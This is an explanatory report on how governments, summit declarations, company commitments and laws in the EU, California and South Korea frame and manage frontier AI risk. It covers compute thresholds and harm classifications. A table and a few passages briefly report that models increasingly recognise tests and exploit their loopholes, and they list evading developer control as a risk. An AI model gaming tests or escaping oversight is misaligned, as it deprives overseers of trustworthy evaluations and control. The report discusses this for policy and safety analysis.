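# Risk-based frameworks for frontier AI safety: how national institutes and international declarations assess and manage risk

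## What governments agreed, and what they mean by risk

Frontier AI safety is the effort to prevent severe harm from frontier AI, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. The harms that concern governments most include help with building biological weapons, large cyberattacks and the loss of human control over AI systems. Since November 2023, when the United Kingdom hosted the first global summit on the subject at Bletchley Park, governments have mostly approached these harms through risk management, which engineers and regulators already apply to aircraft, medical devices and household appliances. In outline, the people responsible for a product identify what could go wrong, decide how much risk they will accept, test the product and act on how the results compare with that limit.

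For frontier AI, developers do most of this work. Several governments have also set up national institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, which are public bodies that test advanced models and develop methods for doing so. Political leaders have set the general direction of the work at four summits: Bletchley Park in 2023, Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026. The summits produced declarations by governments, and two of them also produced voluntary promises by companies. None of these texts is law. The rules that developers are legally required to follow come from legislatures.

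### The vocabulary of risk

The basic definitions come from *Safety aspects* (2014), an ISO/IEC guide for people who write safety standards. Practitioners call it Guide 51. An electric kettle can illustrate the definitions.

Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as the boiling water in a kettle. Severity is how bad the harm would be. The UK's product-safety regulator, OPSS, cites in its risk lexicon a European scheme with four severity categories, from injuries that first aid can treat to lasting damage to health or death. Likelihood is the chance that the harm occurs, and Guide 51 divides it into three parts: exposure to the hazard (how often a small child is in the kitchen while the kettle is hot), the hazardous event (the child pulls the cord) and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm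 (an adult is close enough to catch the kettle). Risk is the combination of likelihood and severity, so a kettle that often causes trivial burns may carry similar risk to one that very rarely causes a terrible burn.

A manufacturer can lower the risk in several ways, which Guide 51 ranks. Safer design comes first, such as a short cord and a wide base. Guards, such as a locking lid, come next because they can fail, and warnings in the manual come last because users may ignore them. The risk left after all these measures, called the residual risk, is never zero. Guide 51 therefore defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level accepted in a given context "based on the current values of society". It also advises writers of standards to avoid the word "safe" where readers could mistake it for a guarantee. By this definition, a kettle can be safe and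 still scald people. Engineers can estimate the number of scalds, but somebody has to make a value judgment about how many are too many.

Discussions of AI also commonly refer to inherent risk, which is the risk before any protective measures, and marginal risk, which is the difference between the risk with a product and the risk under a chosen baseline. For a kettle, the baseline might be the saucepan people would otherwise use to boil water. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a review led from the University of Oxford, reports that AI developers rely heavily on marginal risk but choose different baselines: human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model or a competitor's model. The choice matters because if each new model is compared only with the last one, every increase can look small while the total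 risk keeps rising.

### Five stages and two standards

The most general standard in the field is ISO's *Risk management* (2018), known as ISO 31000, which any organisation can apply to any activity. It remains in force, although ISO has marked it for revision. Ziosi and colleagues adapt its process into five stages, which look like this for the developer of a frontier model:

1. Planning. The developer settles which model and which uses the exercise covers, what it is meant to achieve, and the criteria for judging later whether a risk is acceptable.
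2. Identification. It looks for sources of risk, the events that could follow from them, the controls that already exist and the possible consequences. An ability to find flaws in software is one such source, and an attack on a hospital network is one such event.
3. Analysis. It gathers evidence, from tests of the model and from knowledge of the outside world, to estimate how likely and how severe the consequences are.
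4. Evaluation. It compares the estimate with the criteria from the first stage and decides whether the risk is acceptable.
5. Mitigation. It reduces the risk until it is acceptable, for example by removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests or restricting who can use it.

The process repeats, because a change made in the fifth stage calls for a new analysis. Communication, monitoring and record-keeping run alongside all five stages. The order of planning and evaluation matters most, because a developer that sets its criteria after seeing the test results can always choose a limit that its model meets.

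ISO 31000 and Guide 51 differ in what they count as risk. ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". That effect can be positive, negative or both, according to the notes to the definition, which the European Union's railway agency reprints in ERA's *Risk*. A company could therefore list a missed market opportunity in its risk register alongside a fatal accident. Guide 51 covers only harm, chiefly to people but also to property and the environment. The difference also affects the final stage, which ISO 31000 calls "risk treatment" and defines broadly enough to include buying insurance or simply accepting the risk. Neither makes an injury less likely or less serious, so Ziosi and colleagues exclude both and use "mitigation" only for measures that reduce the harm itself. They follow ISO 31000 for the order of the steps and Guide 51 for the content, and the summit texts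 are easiest to understand in the same way.

The analogy with kettles is limited because a kettle has one intended use and a few foreseeable misuses, while a general-purpose model has too many of both to list briefly. Ziosi and colleagues describe the methods for anticipating such a model's misuse as immature. They add that most AI-specific standards predate frontier models and address narrower systems. The governments that met at Bletchley Park were therefore borrowing a well-tested process that did not quite fit general-purpose models.

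### Bletchley Park and Seoul

According to the *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (UK government, 2023), the United Kingdom called the first summit to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). New Zealand joined the declaration in October 2024.

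The Bletchley Declaration covers two kinds of risk. The first consists of everyday problems such as bias, privacy and deceptive content. The second is particular to frontier AI and arises from intentional misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" (that is, a system pursuing something other than what people meant it to do). The signatories singled out cybersecurity, biotechnology and the amplification of disinformation, and recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Under the declaration, developers of unusually powerful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, which they should meet through safety testing, evaluations and other measures.

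The governments set themselves an agenda of building a shared scientific understanding of the risks and developing "risk-based policies" in each country, with room for different national approaches. In effect, they committed to the early stages of risk management, mainly identification and analysis. They did not define risk or say what level of it would be too high.

Six months later, a smaller group met at leaders' level in Seoul. Ten countries, not including China, and the European Union adopted the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024). The leaders described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "inter-related goals", a grouping that had not been formally made at Bletchley Park. They called for national frameworks to work together "in line with a risk-based approach", recognised the particular responsibility of frontier developers and backed the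 creation of national institutes, but named no specific danger. The next day, ministers from a wider group, 27 countries and the European Union by the Australian government's count, agreed to work on shared risk thresholds. Companies also signed a text in Seoul, which was more consequential than the governments' texts.

### The Seoul commitments, clause by clause

Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Further organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, holds a plain copy of the full text under the same title (2024).

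The central promise was that each company would publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it measures severe risks, where its limits lie and what it does on reaching them. The companies may change their approach as the science develops, provided that they explain the changes in public. They also affirmed a list of current good practices. They would:

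- have people inside and outside the company attack their models in search of severe and novel threats (known as red-teaming);
- work toward sharing information;
- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against hackers and insiders;
- reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
- help users recognise AI-generated sound and images;
- report publicly on what their models can do, where they fall short and which uses are appropriate;
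- give priority to research on societal risks;
- build models that help with the world's greatest challenges.

The eight numbered clauses that follow serve three outcomes. Five of them serve the first, which is that companies identify, assess and manage risks effectively.

Under clause I, companies commit to assessing a model's risks across its life. They agree to do this before deployment in every case, but before and during training only "as appropriate". Companies should consider what the model can do, the setting in which they develop and deploy it, and how well their protective measures work. They should also consider outside results as appropriate, such as those from independent evaluators or their home government.

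Under Clause II, companies set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They check whether a model has crossed a threshold and monitor how close it is. They should define the thresholds with input from trusted actors, explain how they chose them and give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose intolerable risk. The thresholds should also be consistent with any international agreements to which the company's home government is party.

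Under clause III, companies set out how they will find and apply measures to keep risks within the thresholds, such as changing a system's behaviour and putting strong security around unreleased model weights.

Clause IV covers what happens when a model meets or exceeds a threshold. A company continues to develop and deploy the model only if it assesses that the residual risk would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", where no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The UK government repeated this promise in its press release on the day.

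In Clause V, the signatories promise to keep investing in their ability to do all of this, and to contribute to and take into account emerging best practice and international standards.

The second outcome, accountability, has one clause. Under clause VI, companies maintain internal governance to carry out the first five clauses, with assigned roles, responsibilities and enough resources.

The third outcome is transparency. Under clause VII, companies report publicly on how they implement the commitments, except where doing so would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the benefit for society. They should still give trusted actors, such as their home governments, the information they cannot publish. Under clause VIII, they explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it, so a company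 that involves none can comply by saying so.

The commitments cover the five stages fairly completely. Clause I covers identification and analysis, clause II covers setting criteria and comparing risks with them, and clauses III and IV cover mitigation and the decision that follows. The commitments improve on the Bletchley Declaration, whose signatories asked developers to carry out testing but did not ask them to say in advance what result would make them stop.

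A company's promise not to develop or deploy a model depends on three judgments that the company makes itself: where the threshold lies, how large the residual risk is, and whether further mitigation is possible. Outsiders may advise on the threshold and supply evidence about the residual risk, but the text gives them no power to overrule the company on any of the three.

The commitments are also loose about what a threshold is. Under a closing note, companies may define thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, the setting of use or other relevant factors. The only condition in the note is that it should be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached. But clause IV depends on whether residual risk stays below the threshold. If a company sets its threshold at a capability, such as giving a novice useful help with a dangerous pathogen, restricting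 access to the model may lower the risk considerably, but the model still has the capability and is still over the threshold. To apply clause IV, the company must also establish how much risk remains, and the commitments contain no method for doing so.

### What the institutes expect of a risk assessment

On 20 November 2024, six months after the Seoul summit, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes issued its *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, which lists six qualities of a good assessment. The Network is a group of ten such institutes and has since dropped the word "safety" from its name. According to the European Commission, the EU AI Office coordinated the drafting with the United Kingdom.

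An assessment should be actionable, meaning that its result leads to a decision. The institutes suggest estimating risk against stated criteria, "such as tolerance levels or thresholds", and defining the tolerance in advance so that each level of risk corresponds to a set of measures. Example scenarios can show where a threshold lies. Assessors may focus on priority areas, which they can choose by severity, likelihood or how well society could cope with the harm.

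The institutes want risk assessment to be as transparent about its methods and results as safety, privacy and commercial secrecy allow. They also want it to be comprehensive, which means assessors should use several methods, trace findings about a model to their effects on real users, and consider what happens when very many people adopt the system. Estimates should be evidence-based and "falsifiable", so a claim that a model poses little risk must be one that evidence could overturn.

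Fourth, an assessment should be multistakeholder. Computer scientists should work with experts on the harm in question, and assessors should consider the views of companies, academics, civil society and others, including people whom the system may affect directly. An assessment should also be iterative. Assessors should repeat it at regular intervals throughout development and monitor the system after release, since flaws appear once a model is built into products or interacts with other systems. Finally, an assessment should be reproducible, so that an independent evaluator can repeat and check it.

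The first of the six does the most to connect testing with action, and it fits closely with clause II of the Seoul commitments. Transparency and reproducibility are harder to reconcile with secrecy. A full description of a test for biological-weapons knowledge might be dangerous to publish, and outsiders cannot repeat a test on a model they cannot access. The institutes acknowledge the first difficulty and leave the balance to whoever does the assessment. Their statement is guidance that each member of the Network may adapt to its own rules, and it sets no tolerance level.

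### Paris and New Delhi

The statement from the Paris summit in February 2025 focuses on subjects other than safety. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) sets out six priorities, including wider access to AI, innovation without market concentration, good effects on work and environmental sustainability. Safety appears as one adjective in a list of desirable qualities and again in a short paragraph near the end. In that paragraph, the signatories commend the two earlier summits, "note the voluntary commitments launched there" and promise to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity", the only risk they name.

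Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025) reports that 58 countries signed the third summit's statement, which matches the French presidency's list, although that list names Estonia twice. International organisations and a few private bodies also signed. The United States and the United Kingdom, which hosted the first summit, did not. The Council of the European Union's note *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) treats the statement as a non-binding instrument.

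The declaration of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi (2026) went further in the same direction, and the words "risk" and "safety" do not appear in it. It has seven themes: human capital, social empowerment, trustworthiness, energy efficiency, science, access to AI resources, and economic growth with social good. The closest it comes to discussing risk or safety is a passage on secure and trusted AI, in which the endorsers recognise the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures" and technical solutions. They also recognise a Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices. The United States, the United Kingdom and China all endorsed the declaration. By 24 February, 91 countries and international organisations had done so, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

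Companies also signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The signatories were global frontier developers and Indian firms, including Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*. They first committed to publish anonymised, aggregated information on how people use AI, as evidence for policy on jobs, skills and productivity. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* adds that they are to publish it by the next summit. The second commitment is to improve the testing of models in under-represented languages and cultural settings. Neither commitment involves a threshold or a condition for release.

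### From severe risk to adoption

The six texts compare as follows.

| Text | Date | Who endorsed it | Risks named | Duties on developers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1–2 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand later | Misuse, problems of control, cybersecurity, biotechnology, disinformation; also bias and privacy | Strong responsibility for safety, through testing and evaluation | None |
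| Seoul Declaration | 21 May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU | A "broad range of risks", unspecified | Particular responsibility, without detail | None |
| Seoul commitments | 21 May 2024 | 16 companies; others later | Severe risks, for each company to specify | Publish a framework, set thresholds, stop if risks cannot stay below them | Voluntary |
| Paris statement | 11 February 2025 | 57 countries, plus organisations; not the US or UK | Information integrity | None; earlier commitments noted | None |
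| New Delhi Declaration | 19 February 2026 | 91 countries and organisations by 24 February | None | None | None |
| New Delhi commitments | 19 February 2026 | Global frontier developers and Indian firms | None | Publish usage data, test in more languages | Voluntary |

The word "risk", alone or in compounds, occurs 18 times in the Bletchley Declaration, four times in the Seoul Declaration, once in the Paris statement and never in the New Delhi Declaration. These counts exaggerate the early decline, because the Bletchley text is the longest of the four and much of the detail at Seoul had moved into the company commitments, where the word occurs about twenty times. At New Delhi, however, no companion text covered the subject.

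Individual phrases are better evidence. In 2023 governments wrote that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" was "especially urgent". In 2026 they wrote that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The wording is nearly the same, but the later version replaces "risks" with "security aspects" and drops the urgency. The meaning of evaluation has also changed, from finding dangerous capabilities at Bletchley Park to mainly checking, in the New Delhi commitments, whether a model works well for people who do not speak English. Testing in other languages can matter for safety, since a safeguard tested only in English may fail in Hindi, but Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* describes the aim of such tests as better performance for diverse populations.

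The hosts had reasons for the change. DT Next reported that India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, presented the company commitments as part of a "Global South-led perspective" in which fairness and practical results count alongside innovation. The declaration opens with the principle of welfare for all, and the French hosts had already written of the "need and urgency to narrow the inequalities" between countries. The United States and China together control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune. Most of the countries that endorsed the declaration will never have a frontier developer to supervise. They have a more immediate interest in whether their hospitals and schools can get AI that works, and on what terms, than in where a company in California draws its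 threshold.

Critics replied that the severe risks remained. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group on AI risk, told Nolan that delegates discussed issues from child safety to loss of control "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this appeared in the official outcome. Some policymakers at the summit compared it to a trade fair and said the turn from governance to commerce began in Paris. The computer scientist Stuart Russell was less critical, calling it a good sign that there were any commitments at all and hoping they would lead to binding agreements.

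The critics are right that the New Delhi declaration could have included a paragraph on severe risk without weakening its seven themes. Access and safety are compatible, as the leaders at Seoul had said. But some countries might not have signed a declaration with such a paragraph. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, rejected centralised oversight of AI in his speech in New Delhi. Only the first and last of the four declarations have the endorsement of both the United States and China, and hosts who wanted both countries to sign in 2026 could probably ask little of the companies that build frontier models.

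## Deciding which models and which risks to assess

Planning, the first stage of risk management, starts with deciding which models need a full assessment and which harms the assessors will look for. A dangerous model left out at this stage may never be tested, and even careful testers can miss a harm that nobody told them to look for.

### How three laws select models

Legislators have mainly selected models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Some laws also consider the developer's revenue or the model's measured capability.

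The European Union's AI Act uses both compute and capability to decide which general-purpose models face its strictest rules. Under Article 51, these rules apply to models with "high impact capabilities" (European Commission, *Article 51*, text as of 27 July 2026). The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, although the developer may argue otherwise. A model below that threshold can still qualify if tests show such capabilities or if the Commission designates it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The criteria for designation include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, and the types of input and output, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that reproduces the Act.

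California's SB 53 sets a compute threshold ten times higher, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Models below the threshold cannot qualify on the basis of their capabilities. A frontier developer counts as "large", and has heavier duties, if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. An earlier draft set the figure at $100 million, and legislators raised it to meet objections from opponents, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

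Revenue is a guide to whether a company can afford to comply, but a poor guide to whether its model is dangerous. A start-up that has raised billions but sold almost nothing would have only the lighter duties, even if its model were the most capable in the world. The rule on affiliates does at least stop a rich company from avoiding the heavier duties by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary.

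South Korea also uses 10^26, but combines it with two other conditions. According to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, Article 24 of the Enforcement Decree covers AI that took at least 10^26 FLOP to train, applies cutting-edge technology and is likely to affect fundamental rights widely and significantly. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, lists the same conditions. The figure came from a US national security memorandum, according to an Asia Business Daily report published when the decree was in draft. The condition about rights is awkward to apply because officials have to judge a system's likely harm before they know whether its developer must assess that harm. When the law took effect in January 2026, the government believed no model in Korea or abroad met the criteria, according to *South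 Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026).

| Law | Training compute | Other tests | How the line can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption | Measured capability, or designation by the Commission | The Commission amends it by delegated act |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | A state department recommends changes each year and the Legislature decides |
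| South Korea, Decree Article 24 | 10^26 FLOP or more | Cutting-edge technology and a wide effect on fundamental rights, both required | The government amends the decree |

### Estimating a model's compute

A developer can estimate the compute for a model's initial training with a short formula:

compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or fragments of words in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training requires per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameter takes about four more.

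Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, the same model takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and is just over it. It reaches the threshold at about 16.7 trillion tokens. To reach the Californian threshold, the developer would need ten times as many tokens or a larger model. With 400 billion parameters, about 42 trillion tokens would be enough.

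The formula leaves out later training, which can change the answer. SB 53 expressly counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other material modifications, and recital 111 of the EU Act counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. If the developer of the smaller model above used another 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP on reinforcement learning, the total would rise to 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold.

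Second, many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should include only the parameters used. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion per token would need 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens. That is half the compute of the 100-billion-parameter model, although the trillion-parameter model is ten times as large.

### Why the measure weakens, and why lawmakers keep it

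The European Commission explains that the 10^25 FLOP threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, and that training a model at that level was estimated at the time to cost tens of millions of euros. A model's danger doesn't change at that exact point, so the threshold works only while compute and ability rise together. Two developments have weakened that relationship.

The first is better algorithms. Suppose that researchers halve the compute needed for a given level of ability every year. After three years, a model as capable as one that once took 10^25 FLOP would take 1.25 × 10^24, far below the threshold. Meanwhile, the leading developers keep training larger models, so the threshold also applies to models that are no longer near the frontier. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and gives algorithmic improvements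 as an example. The threshold was still 10^25 FLOP in July 2026.

The second development is that gains in capability have increasingly come from training after the initial run and from extra computation when people use a model, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review that governments commissioned at Bletchley Park. The laws count the later training but not the computation during use. A model may solve a problem in an hour that it could not solve in a minute, yet its training compute is the same in both cases.

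Critics have concluded that lawmakers should stop using compute as a measure. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the US think tank ITIF, says compute "is not a reliable predictor of risk" and calls for Korea to remove it from the law. ITIF proposed instead that the country's AI safety institute test models after deployment, in the sectors where they matter most, and monitor failures. Testing after deployment would give regulators better evidence about harms that build up in ordinary use. But it would come too late for a model that could help someone make a weapon, especially if the developer had published the weights, since the developer could not take them back.

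Lawmakers keep using compute as a threshold because a developer can estimate it before training starts and knows it before running any test. SB 53 applies to anyone who has begun to train a model and intends to use enough compute to cross the threshold. A capability test cannot work this early, because there is no model to test. The Act reflects this reasoning by requiring California's Department of Technology, when it reviews the definitions each year, to consider whether a developer can tell in advance that it is covered, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does well on the first two criteria but less well on the third if a developer keeps its parameter and token counts secret, although outsiders can still make rough estimates from the chips and time it used.

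Compute is therefore most useful as a first filter, with capability tests to correct misclassifications. EU law combines the two, but the correction works only if somebody notices a capable model below the compute threshold. California has no such correction for now. Its legislators acknowledged that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and left the problem to future legislation.

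Selecting models for assessment by comparing them with the most advanced ones can leave out older models that are still dangerous. EU law defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the bar rises as the best models improve. But a model that can help a novice with a dangerous pathogen can still do so after better models appear. Its risk falls only if society becomes better protected, for instance through tighter controls on the sale of synthetic DNA.

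### A classification of harms

Once a model is in scope, assessors need to know which harms to look for. The closest thing to an agreed international list is the classification by Bengio and colleagues, who had guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. They sort risks into three groups by how the harm comes about. Malicious use covers harm that a person intends. Malfunctions occur when a system does something its developers and users did not want. Systemic risks arise from widespread use across society, even if nobody misuses the systems and each one works as designed.

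| Category | Risk | Evidence published before December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | AI-generated content and crime | Scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images are well documented, but data on their prevalence are poor |
| Malicious use | Influence and manipulation | AI content can change beliefs as effectively as human writing in experiments; real cases exist but are not widespread |
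| Malicious use | Cyberattacks | Criminals and state-linked groups use AI; in one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the flaws in real software |
| Malicious use | Biological and chemical weapons | Several developers added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would help novices |
| Malfunction | Unreliability | Models invent facts, write faulty code and give misleading advice |
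| Malfunction | Loss of control | Models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them; the authors judged systems of the time not yet capable enough to escape control |
| Systemic | Effects on jobs | Overall employment shows no effect; demand for early-career workers has fallen in some exposed occupations, such as writing |
| Systemic | Loss of human autonomy | Reliance on AI can weaken critical thinking; a small share of users of companion apps show signs of greater loneliness |

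The word "systemic" can confuse readers who also use the EU Act, which applies it to large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. Under the Act, help with a biological weapon is therefore a systemic risk, but Bengio and colleagues classify it as a malicious-use risk.

The 2026 list is shorter than the one in the first edition, published in January 2025, which also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The second edition concentrates on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, because the authors thought a careful review was most valuable where uncertainty was greatest. They left the broader concerns to other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel on AI.

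### What governments actually assess

Official bodies working on frontier AI have narrower lists of risks. The UK AI Security Institute tests whether models can help with chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and whether they behave in ways that could lead to a loss of control. It also studies political persuasion, emotional dependence on AI and criminal uses such as fraud. When the government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025, it announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

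The US centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, known as CAISI until autumn 2026 and now as CAISSI, began with a brief more focused on national security. In June 2025 the Commerce Department told it to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The department also asked it to examine foreign models for security flaws and foreign influence. Its 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek accordingly measured how often they repeated misleading Chinese government narratives, which neither the British institute nor the EU treats as a separate domain.

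Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they meet their legal duties. All signatories to its safety chapter must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other large-scale risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

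Weapons and cyberattacks are on all three lists, probably because the harms are easy to describe, governments already employ specialists in them, and testers can break them into tasks. Loss of control is on the British and European lists but was not among the examples in the original American brief. The effect on jobs is not a testing domain on any of the three lists. A laboratory test could show that a model can do a junior copywriter's work, but whether copywriters lose their jobs depends on employers and demand.

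### How assessors find risks

After listing the domains, assessors have to find the specific events in each that could cause harm, because a domain such as "cyberattack" covers everything from a stolen password to a failed power grid. They have three main sources for identifying these events.

A threat scenario describes who might cause harm, by what steps, and where the model would help. Suppose a moderately skilled criminal group wants to extort money from a water company. It has to find a flaw in the company's software, write code to exploit it, get from the office network to the pumps, and avoid detection while it makes its demand. For each step, assessors ask whether the group could manage without the model and whether the model would change that. If the hard part is reaching the pumps, testing how well the model writes deceptive emails will reveal little about this risk.

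Experts help assessors identify the hardest step in making a biological weapon. A microbiologist may know that a written protocol is easy to obtain but the manual skill to follow it is rare, which would change both the scenario and the test. Bengio and colleagues report that it remains difficult to assess how far material barriers hold back people who want such weapons. Computer scientists are poorly placed to assess this alone because it depends on laboratories and supplies.

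Assessors can also learn from records of past incidents. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) analyses records up to 31 August 2026 from a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and finds harms to rights, physical safety and economic assets. People who write risk scenarios can use such records to check what they imagine against what has already gone wrong. But the monitor draws on news reports, so it favours harms that journalists can see and cannot cover harms that have never happened. The shares in the analysis are also calculated from labels attached to incidents, not from numbers of victims.

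All three sources can miss a risk that nobody has imagined, and a fixed list makes this more likely. Testers design tests for the items on the list, so a model that passes can appear safe in general even though the results cover only those items. Bengio and colleagues note that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, so a list that was complete for one model may be incomplete for the next.

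SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if it involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. On a plain reading, this definition excludes a billion-dollar cyberattack in which criminals direct the model at every step, although criminals already use AI this way. It would also exclude a fault that injures 30 people in each of a hundred separate incidents.

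A closed definition lets a company know what the law requires. The EU Code covers more by requiring developers to assess four named risks and search for others, but a regulator will find it harder to prove that a developer searched badly than that it skipped a named risk. Developers can reduce this gap by asking some testers to look for whatever worries them, without a list, and adding what they find to the next assessment.

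### Do these lists neglect present harms?

Many critics object that this selection favours catastrophes that may never happen over harms that people already suffer, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and loss of work. Changes to the lists of risks partly support this objection. The Bletchley Declaration covered bias and privacy alongside the dangers of frontier AI, but since then the international report has dropped both, and the British government has told its institute not to focus on bias. Ziosi and colleagues still include inequality from biased outputs among the safety risks of frontier AI.

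The objection is less convincing when it treats all misuse as speculative. Fraud, intimate images made without consent and AI-assisted hacking already happen, and they are on the international list. The real omissions are harms that accumulate through many small decisions. If a model slightly marks down one group of job applicants, no single rejection is a catastrophe, and most of the people affected will never find out. Changes in employment and education accumulate in the same way, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* describes the evidence on them as still emerging.

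Defenders of the narrow lists reply that other laws and bodies deal with these harms. South Korea's AI law, for example, has a separate track for "high-impact" uses, including recruitment, loan assessments and healthcare. Providers of high-impact AI must manage its risks and arrange human supervision. The law firm DLA Piper's guide *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* adds that existing rules on personal information and copyright still apply, and that the privacy, communications and competition regulators should continue to handle their own subjects.

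In practice, the Korean track covered almost no services at the start. Jie reports that in January 2026 the government believed no domestic service counted as high-impact, because it reserved the category for fully automated systems. A hiring system would presumably fall outside it if a recruiter looked briefly at the AI-generated ranking before rejecting the bottom half. The government also promised not to investigate or fine companies for at least a year, except in serious cases. DLA Piper finds no clear provision in the Act on unlawful bias, and the duty to assess effects on fundamental rights requires only that companies make an effort. The older privacy and competition laws remained in force, but they were not designed for detecting bias inside a model.

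There is still a good case for dividing the work. If an employer's system discriminates against job applicants, investigators can prove it by comparing thousands of past decisions, and a court can compensate an applicant and order the employer to change the system. Nobody can wait for comparable data on engineered pandemics. Few organisations can test whether a model helps with biological weapons, because the testing requires rare expertise and sometimes secret information, so it makes sense for a small national institute to concentrate on it.

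The division works less well when the harm originates in the model itself. If a thousand companies build recruitment tools on one biased model, a regulator who pursues them separately must address the same fault a thousand times, and only the model's developer can correct it at the source. A national institute can reasonably leave discrimination to another regulator if that regulator has the power and the technical access to examine the model, but if no regulator has both, the harm is outside everyone's scope.

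## Setting the limit on acceptable risk

Under the Seoul commitments, each company decides how much risk is too much by setting thresholds, which are points fixed in advance at which further safety measures become necessary. Most developers define their thresholds by what a model can do, while aviation and nuclear regulators define theirs by how likely people are to be hurt.

### From a tolerable harm to a capability

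A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm. A regulator might rule that a model must not add more than one percentage point to the yearly chance that criminals shut down a city's water supply. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which stated safeguards become necessary. For the same danger, the threshold might be the ability to guide a moderately skilled group from a water company's office network to its pumps. A developer can test for that ability on its own computers, but to apply the risk threshold, it also has to know how many groups would try and how well the water company defends itself.

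*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) explains how to derive a capability threshold from a risk threshold. A company or regulator first decides how much risk it will tolerate. It then builds a risk model, which describes how an AI system's capabilities could lead to harm. Finally, it looks for the level of capability at which the risk of that harm would exceed the limit.

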